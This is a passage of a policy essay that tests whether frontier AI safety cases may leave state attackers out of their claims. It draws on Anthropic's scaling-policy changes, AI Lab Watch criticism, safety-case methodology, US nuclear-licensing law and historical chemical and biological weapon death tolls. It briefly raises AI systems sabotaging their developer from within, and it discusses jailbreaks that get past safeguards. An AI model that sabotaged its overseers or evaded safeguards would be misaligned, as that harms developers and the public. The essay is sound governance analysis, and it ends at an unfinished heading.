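Critics object that nobody has measured state uplift, so developers are assuming what they need to prove. A defender would reply that the assumption comes with a test. The October 2024 *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* (AGORA's copy) already excluded targeted state programs from its security standard because Anthropic expected further testing to confirm that they would gain little. Its only threshold for CBRN weapons then concerned people with basic technical backgrounds, so Anthropic had not defined what result would prove the prediction wrong. In March 2025 it added a threshold for state programs, and from then on it had to show that a model was far enough below that threshold before deploying it with ASL-3 protections.

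The defender would add that no one can directly measure how much a model helps a state program. No government will enrol its weapons program in a trial, and a trial with stand-ins would need hundreds of thousands of teams to detect a small effect. A developer can still test whether the model can perform the difficult tasks, since a model that fails at them can't help much with them. Critics can't measure the risk either, and if developers had to treat every unmeasured risk as large, they could hardly release a capable model to anyone, including people who work on vaccines and network defence.

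I find the point about the test persuasive for weak models, but it loses force as models improve.

 

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.603 on a test of creative biology, where human PhDs scored 0.14, and it passed the upper threshold on three of six tasks in computational biology. Anthropic still judged that the model could not give well-resourced programs substantial help with novel weapons, but conceded that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most. Its conclusion therefore rests on expert judgement of indirect tests.

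The test has also become narrower. In 2025, a model could cross the threshold for state programs by "substantially accelerating existing processes", which would include faster production of a known agent. The corresponding threshold in the July 2026 policy covers only novel weapons. Anthropic therefore no longer has a threshold that could prove its prediction wrong for state programs that want a known agent, and the critics' objection still applies to those programs.

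## The case that leaving states out defeats the argument

A critic can accept that state uplift may be small and still reject the safety argument, because the developer's conclusion goes beyond its evidence. Red-teaming shows that people with the resources of a bounty hunter rarely get past the safeguards. To conclude from this that the risk of catastrophic misuse is low, the developer must also assume that attackers outside the classes its argument covers would not add much risk. A developer that leaves states out without saying so never makes that assumption explicit.

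### A conclusion wider than its evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as an argument that a system is safe enough "in a given operational context". The developer has to specify the conditions under which the argument holds. Reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, so failing to mention state attackers counts against the developer.

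Every safety case has a limited scope, and developers can cite this to defend leaving states out. But Buhl and colleagues use "operational context" to mean chiefly who can use the model and in what ways, and in their sketch of a typical release, anyone with a free online account can use it. A developer can narrow that context by vetting its customers, much as an airline can keep an aircraft certified only for daylight on the ground at night. Assessing the model only against novices doesn't narrow it, because the developer still serves everyone who signs up.

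Buhl and colleagues also require a safety case to justify the developer's policy, by explaining why a developer that follows it avoids unacceptable risk. The developer therefore can't defend leaving states out just by saying that its own policy puts them out of scope.

Anthropic's Deployment Standard sets a similar test. Its first criterion is a compelling case that the company has sufficiently mapped out the threats and the ways an adversary could catastrophically misuse the model. When Anthropic listed its evidence for each criterion in May 2025, the only entry for this one was "expert engagements", meaning consultations with Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and others. Anthropic withheld details of the threat models to avoid encouraging attempts. That is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether the experts considered state programs or why they set them aside.

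The same report has a mismatch over weapons that is easier to examine because Anthropic explained it. Anthropic concluded that its measures made it robust to persistent misuse of the model's CBRN-related capabilities, although its new classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. In a footnote to the release announcement, reproduced on the website AI for Less Suffering, Anthropic explained that it believed biological weapons account for "the vast majority of the risk". Readers may disagree with that premise, but they can assess it. The papers contain no comparable statement about states and misuse of the deployed model.

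The mismatch also grows as safeguards improve, because states then account for a larger share of the remaining risk. Better red-teaming results are progress, but each further improvement addresses a smaller share of that risk.

### The history of the insider exclusion

An attacker may still matter a great deal even if a developer leaves it out because the developer has no adequate defence against it. By 2026, Anthropic's stated reason for leaving states out of its claims about theft had moved closer to this one, and one critic suspects that the lack of an adequate defence also explains an exclusion covering Anthropic's own staff.

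This criticism comes from AI Lab Watch, a site that scores AI companies on safety. Its article *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reviews claims by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI after all four said their best models might have dangerous biological capabilities. In the site's reading, the companies accept that such models could substantially help "extremists—but not states" make bioweapons. They therefore have to keep extremists from misusing the hosted model or obtaining its weights.

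AI Lab Watch judged Anthropic's security adequate for current models if it was as good as the company claimed, but called the insider exclusion "dubious". The exclusion probably applies to many employees, and an outsider who hacks one of them gains the same access. AI Lab Watch also charged that Anthropic added the exclusion just before it had to meet the standard, "presumably because Anthropic couldn't meet the old standard".

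Anthropic's own documents give the dates.

| Date | Step | Insiders left out |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Version 2.1 of the policy | "Highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" |
| 14 May 2025 | Version 2.2 of the policy | All state-compromised insiders, and anyone who has or can request access to systems that process the weights |
| 22 May 2025 | Release of Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 | As in version 2.2 |
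| February 2026 | Risk Report | Sophisticated insiders, now for misuse as well as theft |

AI Lab Watch is right about the timing, since the change and the release were only eight days apart. It is also right that Anthropic had to meet the standard, although the company called the new protections precautionary. Anthropic's policy required it to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below. If Anthropic then failed to meet the ASL-3 standards, it had to restrict deployment.

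The change was larger than the "minor revision" that Anthropic (2026) calls it in its log of policy versions. In March, Anthropic had promised controls against "most insider risk", but in May it promised them against "basic insider risk". "Sophisticated" in the new version refers to access rather than skill, so a careless engineer who can request an hour on the right system counts as a sophisticated insider. The main text still listed "internal employees" among the attackers in scope, and the exclusion was in a footnote.

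Anthropic explained that it left states out partly because it considered universal jailbreaks the more likely danger. It gave a separate reason for models that can automate the work of a junior AI researcher. With those models, it worried mostly about AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

Both reasons were available six weeks earlier, when Anthropic published the narrower exclusion, and it cited no new finding. Its explanation therefore accounts for the content of the change but not its timing. Anthropic may have been unable to meet the old wording, as AI Lab Watch presumes, or nobody may have examined the footnote closely until the company had to certify that it complied. The documents don't show which. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that outsiders cannot easily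 distinguish legitimate adaptation from weakened commitments without change logs and justifications, but this change is hard to classify even though Anthropic published both.

AI Lab Watch supports only part of the critics' case. It considers misuse of hosted models a relatively small problem, and it thinks that even a safety-focused company should not adopt state-proof security alone, partly because less careful competitors would rush it. It also complained that companies avoid discussing what happens if a sophisticated thief steals the weights and they spread. Anthropic has since discussed this possibility in its Risk Report.

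A defender could say that protection against states was always meant for the next level, ASL-4. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic activated ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and Anthropic had announced in March 2025 that it would no longer define the next level's evaluations in advance. By then it had published a capability threshold for state programs and the general aim of protecting the weights from state-level thieves. Readers could tell roughly when such protection would become necessary, but almost nothing about what it would involve.

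### What an unanswered doubt does to the main claim

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examine how doubts about one part of a safety case affect the rest. They give developers a checklist of common "defeaters", meaning information that challenges any part of the argument. The checklist covers whether the developer has accounted for attackers with unknown capabilities, such as a sophisticated group that uses undisclosed AI tools, and for unknown types of abuser, including insiders and organised groups. It also recommends "completeness claims", which make explicit where a step depends on having identified every relevant case. The missing premise about states is one such claim.

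If a developer investigates a doubt and can neither confirm nor refute it, the affected claim counts as "unsupported", and so does every claim that rests on it, up to the top of the argument. By this rule, a single unresolved doubt about state attackers leaves the top claim, "the risk of misuse is low", unsupported.

Barrett and colleagues wrote their checklist for arguments that a model is too weak to help with cyberattacks even without safeguards. The rule concerns the structure of arguments, so it also applies to arguments that rely on safeguards. Who the attacker is probably matters more for these arguments, because a classifier that stops a student may fail against a professional team, while a model that cannot find a vulnerability is of little use to any attacker.

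They also describe a way to put numbers on confidence. If a claim C rests on supporting claims S₁ to Sₙ, and on a side-claim W that these are sufficient, then

P(C) = P(W) × P(S₁) × … × P(Sₙ)

provided the claims are independent. Let the supporting claims be that the safeguards stop each covered class, and let W be that no other class adds much risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's board is certain of every supporting claim but only 60% confident in W. Its confidence in C can't then exceed 60%, whether or not the claims are independent. More red-teaming of the usual kind would not help, because it bears on the supporting claims and leaves W where it was. The 60% measures how well this argument supports the conclusion, and the risk could still be low for reasons the argument doesn't include.

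Barrett and colleagues calculated that in a safety case fragment with seven components, each component would need about 99.3% confidence to give 95% overall. They expect such levels to be very hard to reach, so a critic who insisted on them would have to reject nearly every safety case, including one that covered states. Barrett and colleagues do allow minor doubts to remain if someone explicitly assesses and accepts the risk they carry. A developer could leave states out on that basis, but it would have to record why it considers the doubt minor.

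Few developers have published such reasoning. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or the steps by which a model could lead to harm. Meta scored best on this, at 41%, but the scenario that Stelling and colleagues reproduce from its framework describes the target (a fully patched corporate network) and the capabilities needed, but not the attacker.

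Ten of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on monitoring outside changes that affect the risk, such as growth in attackers' capabilities. None scored above 50% on showing that its thresholds and safeguards together keep the residual risk within its stated tolerance.

These scores measure what companies promise in their general frameworks, without testing those promises. The Emirati company G42, whose framework the study's own organisation helped write, scored 90% on one security criterion with wording that explicitly includes state-sponsored thieves, but the score doesn't show that G42 could keep such thieves out. The study also left out reports on particular models, where Anthropic does much of its threat modelling, and Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that Stelling and colleagues rated.

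### Whether the conditions survive in summaries

Critics also worry about readers who see only the conclusion. Anthropic's May 2025 claims offer a small test of this concern. The company made them in a policy, a report and an announcement (*Activating ASL3 protections*), and the press then summarised them, for example in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025).

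| Where the claim appears | Theft of the weights | Misuse of the deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Full list of attackers in and out of scope | No attacker class named |
| Report, abstract | "Non-state threat actors" | No attacker class named |
| Report, conclusion on deployment | Not covered | No attacker class named |
| Announcement, main text | "Sophisticated non-state attackers" | The same |
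| Announcement, footnote | States out, unless they use known methods; sophisticated insiders out | The same |
| Crouse, summary line | Measures to prevent "anyone" from stealing the weights | No attacker class named |

Anthropic's abstract and announcement kept the condition on theft, but the press summary dropped it. The summary is a single line in one trade article, so it isn't enough to tell how often this happens. For misuse, there was no condition to drop until the announcement put states out of scope. The critics' worry therefore applies more to the original conclusion than to careless summaries.

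According to AI Lab Watch, xAI claimed only that its security would stop "a motivated non-state actor", a claim the site found very implausible. OpenAI wrote that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks but didn't say which thieves it thought its weights were secure against.

The people who approve a release at Anthropic should see more than the safety argument's conclusion. Under the 2025 policy, the full safeguards report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided on the release, and then to the board. Customers, journalists and legislators are more likely to rely on a summary.

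### The reply that a conditional claim is not false

Defenders can answer that leaving some attackers out of a claim doesn't make it false. If the safeguards make catastrophic misuse by novices and small groups unlikely, that remains true whatever governments do. The rules that Barrett and colleagues follow support this reply because they distinguish unsupported claims from false ones. If the developer never assessed a state program, the broad conclusion is unsupported. To show that it is false, critics would need evidence that the model adds substantial risk through states.

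The reply defends only the narrow claim. A developer that wants to say the overall risk of misuse is low must add evidence about the attackers it left out, or else narrow its conclusion. Anthropic added such evidence when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not substantially help state programs develop novel weapons. In May 2025, it could have narrowed its conclusion by writing that its measures made Opus 4 robust to persistent misuse by individuals and small groups seeking biological weapons. That wording would have fitted the evidence much better and made clear that the company had made no claim about whether its safeguards would stop a government.

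## The case for making governments carry the excluded risk

If a developer claims protection only against individuals and small groups, someone else has to deal with state programs. Governments are the natural candidates, since they have armed forces, intelligence services and diplomats. On this view, a private company may leave enemy states out of its safety argument if a government has accepted that part of the risk and has the means to reduce it. Accepting the risk doesn't make the public safer if the government can't reduce it, and a government with no duty to act may never use the means it has.

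The United States has divided responsibility for its nuclear power plants in this way since 1967, and opponents have challenged the arrangement in court several times.

### The "Enemy of the State" rule

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the US, inherited a one-sentence rule from the Atomic Energy Commission, 10 CFR 50.13, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967). Under this rule, an applicant for a reactor licence does not have to provide "design features or other measures for the specific purpose of protection" against attack or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts* (2007) extended the exclusion to newer kinds of approval, such as certified reactor designs. The words "specific purpose" limit the exclusion, so an operator still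 has to build the massive containment needed in case of accidents, which would also help in an attack.

The rule's first test in court was the D.C. Circuit's *Paul Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968). Florida Power & Light wanted to build two reactors about 25 miles south of Miami. Siegel, a Miami resident who argued his own case, feared a bombing attack from Cuba during the four decades he expected the reactors to run. The licensing board let him take part but, on the Commission's instructions, stopped him from questioning witnesses about enemy attack.

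The Commission gave three reasons. A civilian company could not predict the form of an attack and design against it. Defence had always been the military's task, with all citizens sharing the burden. Much of the relevant information was secret, and the rest was better not discussed in public. AI developers use a version of the first reason when they argue that they cannot test against a government, and a version of the third when they withhold their threat models.

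The court upheld the rule, but it decided only whether Congress had given the Commission the authority to leave enemy attack out of licensing. The judges thought Congress expected an applicant to prove its plant secure against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not against whatever attack a foreign enemy might be able to mount in 1984. They did not find that an attack was unlikely or would do little harm. *Siegel* therefore supports a public body that draws such a line under powers from Congress much more than it supports a company that draws the line for itself.

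The Commission approved its draft rule the day before the licensing board heard arguments about whether to let Siegel take part. Anthropic similarly changed its insider exclusion shortly before it had to meet the standard. But the Commission said it was writing down an existing practice, invited public comment on the draft, and then had to defend the rule in court.

The Commission called enemy attack a risk "shared by the nation as a whole". But when Congress provided insurance and government indemnities in 1957 for people injured in a nuclear incident, it excluded claims arising from an act of war.

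### The design basis threat

The exclusion is narrower than it sounds, because operators must also defend their plants against a defined attacker, called the design basis threat. The NRC explains it as a general description of potential attackers whom a plant's protection must withstand "with high assurance". The list is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical Protection of Plants and Materials* (1973). In the version in force in June 2026, a power plant has to be ready for

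- several teams with military training who enter at different points and are willing to die
- automatic weapons and explosives
- a knowledgeable insider who disables alarms or joins the fighting
- bombs in trucks and boats
- a cyberattack.

The number of attackers and their exact weapons are secret. According to the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), those details come largely from intelligence, and the NRC has reviewed the threat with intelligence and law enforcement agencies since 1979.

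The first version of the list, in 1977, covered people with hand-held weapons and possibly inside information. The NRC added vehicle bombs in 1994, after an intrusion at a plant and the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, and suicide attackers, boats and cyberattacks in 2007. Both times, it rejected the argument that 10 CFR 50.13 excused operators from preparing for the new threats. As the Ninth Circuit explained in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), the NRC's test is whether a private security force can reasonably be expected to defeat the attack, regardless of the attacker's identity, sponsor or nationality. Commandos sent by a foreign government are therefore in scope if they arrive by truck with rifles, but a missile is not.

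*Public Citizen* was about aircraft attacks, which the NRC had left out of the 2007 list because private guards cannot shoot down an airliner. The Ninth Circuit accepted this, partly because other federal agencies were working to prevent such attacks and operators had to take measures to limit the damage from a crash. The NRC had also held an exercise on aircraft attacks in 2006 that settled what it, the FBI and the departments of Defense and Homeland Security would each do. The court held, quoting an earlier ruling by another appeals court, that relying on other agencies in this way was "not equivalent to ignoring the risk". It added that the very broad discretion granted in *Siegel* would no longer apply, since the NRC had set design basis threats and Congress had told it which factors to consider.

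One judge, Sidney Thomas, agreed that public and private forces could split the work but dissented over aircraft. The NRC had cited engineering studies to conclude that a crash was unlikely to damage the reactor core and release dangerous radioactivity. Thomas found that every study in the record before the court concluded instead that some plants might not withstand an airliner crash. If he was right, the NRC had handed part of a risk to other agencies and called the rest small without good evidence.

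Anthropic's 2025 standard against theft drew the line differently from the NRC. It left out state programs that specifically target the company, so coverage depended partly on who had sent the attacker. The NRC's approach would cover an intelligence officer who opens an ordinary account and tries publicly known jailbreaks, because a developer can reasonably be expected to stop that. It would also cover a sophisticated insider. Anthropic's 2026 section on weight security is closer to the NRC's approach because it excludes attackers by their means.

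### Whether an excluded attack must still be weighed

Even if an operator doesn't have to defend against an attack, the licensing authority may have to consider its consequences before granting the licence. Two federal appeals courts have disagreed about this, in cases that concerned terrorists rather than foreign armies. Both cases arose under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions but does not dictate what they decide.

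In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), local and environmental groups challenged a storage site for spent fuel at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. The NRC had licensed the storage of up to 140 casks of fuel without studying how a terrorist attack on them would affect the environment. The Ninth Circuit found the NRC's reasons for not doing that study unreasonable and sent the case back to the agency.

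In *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009), New Jersey wanted the NRC to study an aircraft attack before it renewed the Oyster Creek plant's licence for 20 years. The Third Circuit sided with the NRC. The table shows how each court dealt with the four reasons the NRC gave in the Diablo Canyon case.

| The NRC's reason for not studying an attack | Ninth Circuit, 2006 | Third Circuit, 2009 |
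|---|---|---|
| An attack is too far removed from the licensing decision | Rejected. An attack is not "remote and highly speculative" | Accepted. A criminal act and a failure of government defences would have to come in between |
| Nobody can quantify the risk | Rejected. The NRC can study likely methods and consequences without a probability | New Jersey had to show that a more meaningful study was possible, and did not |
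| The law does not require a worst-case analysis | True, but the groups had asked for the range of likely effects | Not discussed |
| A public process is the wrong place for security secrets | Rejected. Secrecy may change the procedure but does not cancel the duty | Counted in the NRC's favour |

The Ninth Circuit also thought it contradictory for the NRC to conduct a "top to bottom" review of security against terrorists while maintaining, as a matter of law, that terrorism was too speculative to study. The Third Circuit replied that taking precautions against a risk does not in itself create a duty to analyse it under NEPA.

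The Third Circuit relied mainly on causation. Under Supreme Court precedent, an agency must study only effects that have a "reasonably close causal relationship" to its decision, and the judges read this as roughly the limit of what the agency controls. The NRC controls the equipment inside a plant but has no authority over the airspace above it. The judges compared the case with an earlier one, in which the same court had held that the makers of the fertiliser used in the 1993 World Trade Center bomb were not responsible because the terrorists' own acts broke the chain of causation.

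The Third Circuit also found, as an independent ground for its decision, that the NRC had already assessed the risk of an attack. In a general study of licence renewals, the NRC had concluded that the risk from sabotage was small and that the damage would be no worse than in a severe accident. It had also examined ways to limit severe accidents at Oyster Creek specifically. So even the court that accepted the exclusion could point to a written assessment of what a successful attack would do.

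Within two weeks of the second ruling, Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) described the conflict between the two as a circuit split. Later cases suggest that the duty to weigh an attack is fairly light. After the 2006 ruling, the NRC wrote a supplemental assessment for Diablo Canyon, and the Ninth Circuit rejected a challenge to it in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2011). The court still applied the duty in *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), which concerned a Navy site in downtown San Diego, and held that the federal defendants had done enough.

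The Ninth Circuit's answer on quantification is directly relevant to the dispute over how much AI helps state attackers. A developer that cannot measure how much its model helps a weapons program can still describe which programs might use it, which tasks slow them down, and what harm would follow if they succeeded. Anthropic did part of this when it assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could help state programs develop novel weapons.

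The Third Circuit's reasoning is harder for a developer to rely on. A developer does not control what a government does with an answer, but it decides who gets an account, which questions the model answers and whether to release the model. The fertiliser case is a closer match, because a company also sold a product with ordinary uses and someone else turned it into a weapon. But that case settled whether the makers were legally liable, and a developer could escape liability for a release that was still a bad decision.

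The court also cited the government's own defences as a reason to consider an attack remote, since the Federal Aviation Administration and the Department of Defense would both have to fail first. If a state program secretly uses a commercial model, it is much less clear which agency would have to fail between the model's release and the harm.

### Where the comparison with a reactor breaks down

Stealing model weights is much like attacking a power plant. The thief has to get into particular buildings or networks, often in the developer's own country, where police and intelligence services already have a duty to protect them. A government could reasonably specify which thieves a developer must be able to stop and take responsibility for the rest.

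Misuse is different because the state program is a user. It can connect from anywhere, perhaps through a front company, and its requests are mixed in with everyone else's. In *Public Citizen*, the Ninth Circuit thought it reasonable to treat aircraft differently from trucks and boats because there are far fewer of them, they are more heavily regulated, and federal agencies monitor the airspace. By contrast, nobody outside the company routinely watches what users ask a commercial model. An air force can defend a reactor without the operator's help, but an intelligence service that wanted to stop a weapons program from using a model would need the developer's records or its own access to users' conversations. The developer would still have to do part of the work, and other users would lose some privacy.

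The victims may also live in another country. When the Atomic Energy Commission called enemy attack a risk shared by the nation, the people near the reactor were citizens of the country that licensed it and could vote out the government that had accepted the risk for them. If a state uses an American model to build a weapon and releases the weapon in a third country, the victims will have had no part in the decision to accept that risk. The US government can accept a risk on behalf of Americans, but it has no standing to accept one for people in other countries.

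The NRC could also assume a rough upper limit on the damage, since it expected sabotage to release no more radioactivity than the severe accidents it had already studied. Weapons programs have no comparable limit. A developer that has prepared for misuse by novices can't assume that a state's success would do no more harm than a novice's.

Defenders of excluding state attackers can reply that governments already do most of the work of managing this risk through arms treaties, intelligence work and preparation for epidemics. This reply is good for total risk but weaker for the risk a model adds, because an agency that does not know how much the model has helped a weapons program has no reason to change its plans.

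### Who has accepted the risk

As of October 2026, neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a public rule for AI like 10 CFR 50.13, one that relieves developers of responsibility for state attackers because a government defends against them.

The two governments' AI institutes are not set up to fill this role. The UK AI Security Institute tests models and advises developers on how to evaluate safeguards. In the US, the Commerce Department created the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to work with developers on testing and standards, largely through voluntary agreements. Government testers could find that a model would help a state program, and they may know things about weapons that a company does not. But neither institute has forces, inspectors or spies of its own, so it would fail the second condition even if it formally accepted the risk.

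Intelligence agencies are better equipped than developers to identify state attackers, and they can warn a developer that a customer is a front for a foreign weapons program. In the nuclear system, however, shared intelligence adds to the operator's duties, because the NRC uses it to decide what a plant must withstand. A warning about a front company would similarly give the developer another account to close, and the developer would still be responsible for the fronts that nobody had identified.

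With export controls, a government acts on the risk more directly. In the episode with Claude Fable and Claude Mythos that Ben_N describes, US officials themselves decided what to do about foreign users. They had legal power over access but could not use it selectively without better information from Anthropic about who its users were.

A developer that relies on governments to handle state programs therefore needs evidence that they will, just as it needs evidence for the claim that state uplift is small. The NRC's defence of its decision on aircraft shows what that evidence might include: which agencies have taken on the threat, what they have agreed to do, and what the operator does to limit the harm if they fail.

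## Who has killed with chemical and biological weapons

Measured by deaths, history supports critics who see state programs as the main danger. Governments have caused more than 99% of known deaths from chemical weapons, and by most ways of counting the same is true of biological weapons. The biological share is less certain because it depends almost entirely on Japan's campaign in China in the 1930s and 1940s, and the highest estimate of deaths there is about a hundred times the lowest.

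### Deaths from chemical weapons

Most of these deaths occurred in the First World War, when armies on both sides used chlorine, phosgene and mustard gas. The British group Scientists for Global Responsibility estimates that about 88,500 of the 1.24 million casualties died. Two medical articles, *Trauma-toxicology* and *Responding to chemical weapons violations in Syria*, give death tolls of about 90,000 and 100,000, respectively.

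These totals agree more closely than the evidence justifies. Germany, France, the British Empire and the United States kept the best records, and together they lost about 26,600 people to gas. The usual total also includes 56,000 Russian deaths, which is close to a guess. Faith (2016), in *Gas Warfare*, calls the casualty data "inherently inaccurate" and gives figures only for the four countries with dependable records.

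Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents in the 1980s, in its war with Iran and against its own Kurdish population. SGR estimates about 20,000 deaths for Iran, a figure it marks with a question mark, and about 5,000 for Iraqi Kurdistan in 1988, the year of the attack on the town of Halabja.

The Syrian government killed at least 83 people with sarin, a nerve agent, at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, according to *Responding to chemical weapons violations in Syria*. An attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, had killed many more in August 2013. The US government blamed the Syrian government and counted 1,429 dead, while other counts were in the hundreds.

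Non-state groups have killed far fewer people with chemicals. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that expected the apocalypse, released sarin in the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 1999) reports 13 deaths and more than 5,500 injuries. The sect had killed seven or eight people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto the year before. Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, used chlorine and mustard gas dozens of times. These attacks injured many people but apparently killed few, and there is no agreed total. The calculations below assume they killed 100 people, which is probably too many.

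### Deaths from biological weapons

*A Short History of Biological Warfare* (Carus, 2017) concludes that almost all known victims of biological warfare were Chinese, most of them civilians, killed by Japanese forces. The Japanese army ran a network of laboratories, the best known of which was Unit 731. Its staff, who numbered 10,045 by the end of 1939, experimented on prisoners and attacked Chinese cities from the air.

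*Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* (Tsuneishi, 2005) documents the deaths of 850 prisoners in experiments by July 1943. Specialists widely accept 3,000 deaths at the main site by the end of the war. The deadliest of the early raids on cities, at Ningbo in October 1940, killed 106 people, whom two local researchers later traced by name. The army's largest biological attack, in Zhejiang province in 1942, killed more than 1,700 of Japan's own soldiers, according to a captured Japanese medic who thought the true number was considerably higher. The total for the main site, Ningbo and Zhejiang is about 4,800, which is a minimum because Tsuneishi gives no figure for the Chinese dead in Zhejiang.

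Other estimates are far higher. The American historian Sheldon Harris thought 10,000 to 12,000 prisoners died in experiments and attacks on more than 70 cities and towns killed another 300,000 to 500,000 civilians. His figures appear in a blog post, Gormogons' *Biological warfare in the 1940s* (2010). *Biological Warfare in the Korean War*, an article on later allegations, gives a similar figure of 400,000 civilian deaths. Frischknecht's *The History of Biological Warfare* gives a middle estimate of several tens of thousands killed worldwide in the last century, mainly in China.

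Archival research is unlikely to settle the death toll, because the Japanese authorities destroyed research sites and documents after the surrender. Infectious disease was already killing large numbers of people in wartime China, so any total depends on how many deaths in later outbreaks a historian attributes to the attacks.

The best-known deaths since then resulted from an accident in 1979, when a Soviet biological weapons facility in Sverdlovsk released anthrax into the air. The Heritage Foundation's *Understanding the Bioterrorist Threat* gives 66 deaths. The Jewish Virtual Library repeats an estimate of 400 to 1,200 published in 1991, the year before Russia admitted that its military was responsible.

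*Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998) is the most useful source on non-state attackers. Carus later extended the survey to the end of 2000. He confirmed 881 victims of biological attacks by terrorists and criminals since 1900. Ten of them died, all killed by criminals with personal or financial motives.

Most of the 881 were victims of the Rajneeshees, a religious group with a large commune in rural Oregon. In 1984 its members contaminated restaurant salad bars with bacteria that cause food poisoning. An estimated 751 people fell ill and about 45 went to hospital, but nobody died. In 2001, letters containing anthrax infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. The FBI attributed the letters to a scientist at a US Army laboratory.

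| Event | Responsible | Deaths used here | Range of estimates | Source of the figure used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chemical** | | | | |
| First World War | Governments on both sides | 88,500 | 88,500 to 100,000 | SGR |
| Iran–Iraq War, Iranian victims | Iraqi government | 20,000 | Uncertain | SGR |
| Halabja and other attacks on Kurds, 1988 | Iraqi government | 5,000 | About 5,000 | SGR |
| Ghouta, 2013 | Syrian government | 1,429 | Hundreds to 1,429 | US government |
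| Khan Shaykhun, 2017 | Syrian government | 83 | At least 83 | *Responding to chemical weapons violations in Syria* |
| Sarin attacks, 1994 and 1995 | Aum Shinrikyo | 20 | 20 to 21 | Zanders for Tokyo |
| Attacks in Iraq and Syria | Islamic State | 100 | No agreed total | Allowance |
| **Biological** | | | | |
| Experiments and attacks in China | Japanese army | 4,806 | 4,806 to 512,000 | Tsuneishi |
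| Sverdlovsk accident, 1979 | Soviet government | 66 | 66 to 1,200 | Heritage Foundation |
| Criminal cases, 1900 to 2000 | Individuals | 10 | 10 confirmed | Carus |
| Salad bar poisonings, 1984 | Rajneeshees | 0 | 0 | Carus |
| Failed attacks, 1990s | Aum Shinrikyo | 0 | 0 | Carus |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Individual | 5 | 5 | Official count |

### How the state share changes with the definition

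Adding up the table under different definitions gives these shares.

| Deaths counted | States | Non-state attackers | State share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, whole table | 115,012 | 120 | 99.9% |
| Chemical, with the Nazi gas chambers | Over 2.1 million | 120 | Over 99.99% |
| Chemical, without the First World War | 26,512 | 120 | 99.5% |
| Chemical, since 1990 | 1,512 | 120 | 93% |
| Biological, lowest estimate for China | 4,872 | 15 | 99.7% |
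| Biological, highest estimate for China | 512,066 | 15 | Over 99.99% |
| Biological, only deliberate attacks with a documented toll | 106 | 15 | 88% |
| Biological, since 1945 | 66 | 6 | 92% |
| Biological, since 1945, without accidents | 0 | 6 | 0% |

The chemical share hardly changes over the century as a whole. Nazi Germany murdered more than two million people with gas in its extermination camps, and if the table included these deaths, they would make up about 95% of all chemical deaths. A tally of government killings with poison should count them, but they are a poor guide to future attacks with chemical weapons because the victims were prisoners and the killers did not have to reach people in the open. The table also leaves out other uses of gas by states, such as Italy's in Ethiopia and Japan's in China, which would raise the state share further.

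States' share of chemical weapons deaths is less certain for recent decades. If Ghouta killed 300 people instead of 1,429, the share since 1990 falls from 93% to 76%. The share also depends on how one classifies Islamic State, which governed cities and collected taxes while using chemical weapons. Counting it as a state would bring the share back up to about 99%.

The choice of estimate for China changes the number of deaths by half a million but barely changes states' share of deaths from biological weapons. The definition of an attack matters much more. The strictest definition excludes prisoners killed in experiments, soldiers killed by their own side's weapons, and accidents. That leaves states with little more than the 106 deaths at Ningbo, compared with 15 deaths caused by non-state attackers. Carus also mentions an unconfirmed claim that the Polish resistance killed 200 Germans with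 biological agents during the Second World War. If that were true, states' share under the strictest definition would be only 33%.

The state share since 1945 is 92% with the Sverdlovsk accident and zero without it. These rows leave out covert killings by governments, for which the total is unknown. Carus found compelling evidence of covert state activity in 11 cases. One covert killing, probably by the Bulgarian secret service, was that of the dissident Georgi Markov, who was poisoned with ricin in London in 1978. Adding his death would raise the last row to 14%.

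Whether the count should include accidents depends on its purpose. Accidents aren't evidence that a government is willing to attack anyone. But they should be counted in a safety argument, because a commercial model that helped a government start or expand a weapons program would also add to the risk of accidents that kill people downwind.

Non-state attackers have made more attempts than governments but killed fewer people. Carus confirmed 180 cases in which terrorists, criminals or unidentified people used, acquired, threatened to use or took an interest in biological agents. Of these, 137 were only threats or hoaxes, and in 21 the perpetrators acquired an agent and used it or tried to. In the formula for added risk, non-state attackers therefore have more attempts a year but fewer deaths per success than states.

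### Why most non-state attempts failed

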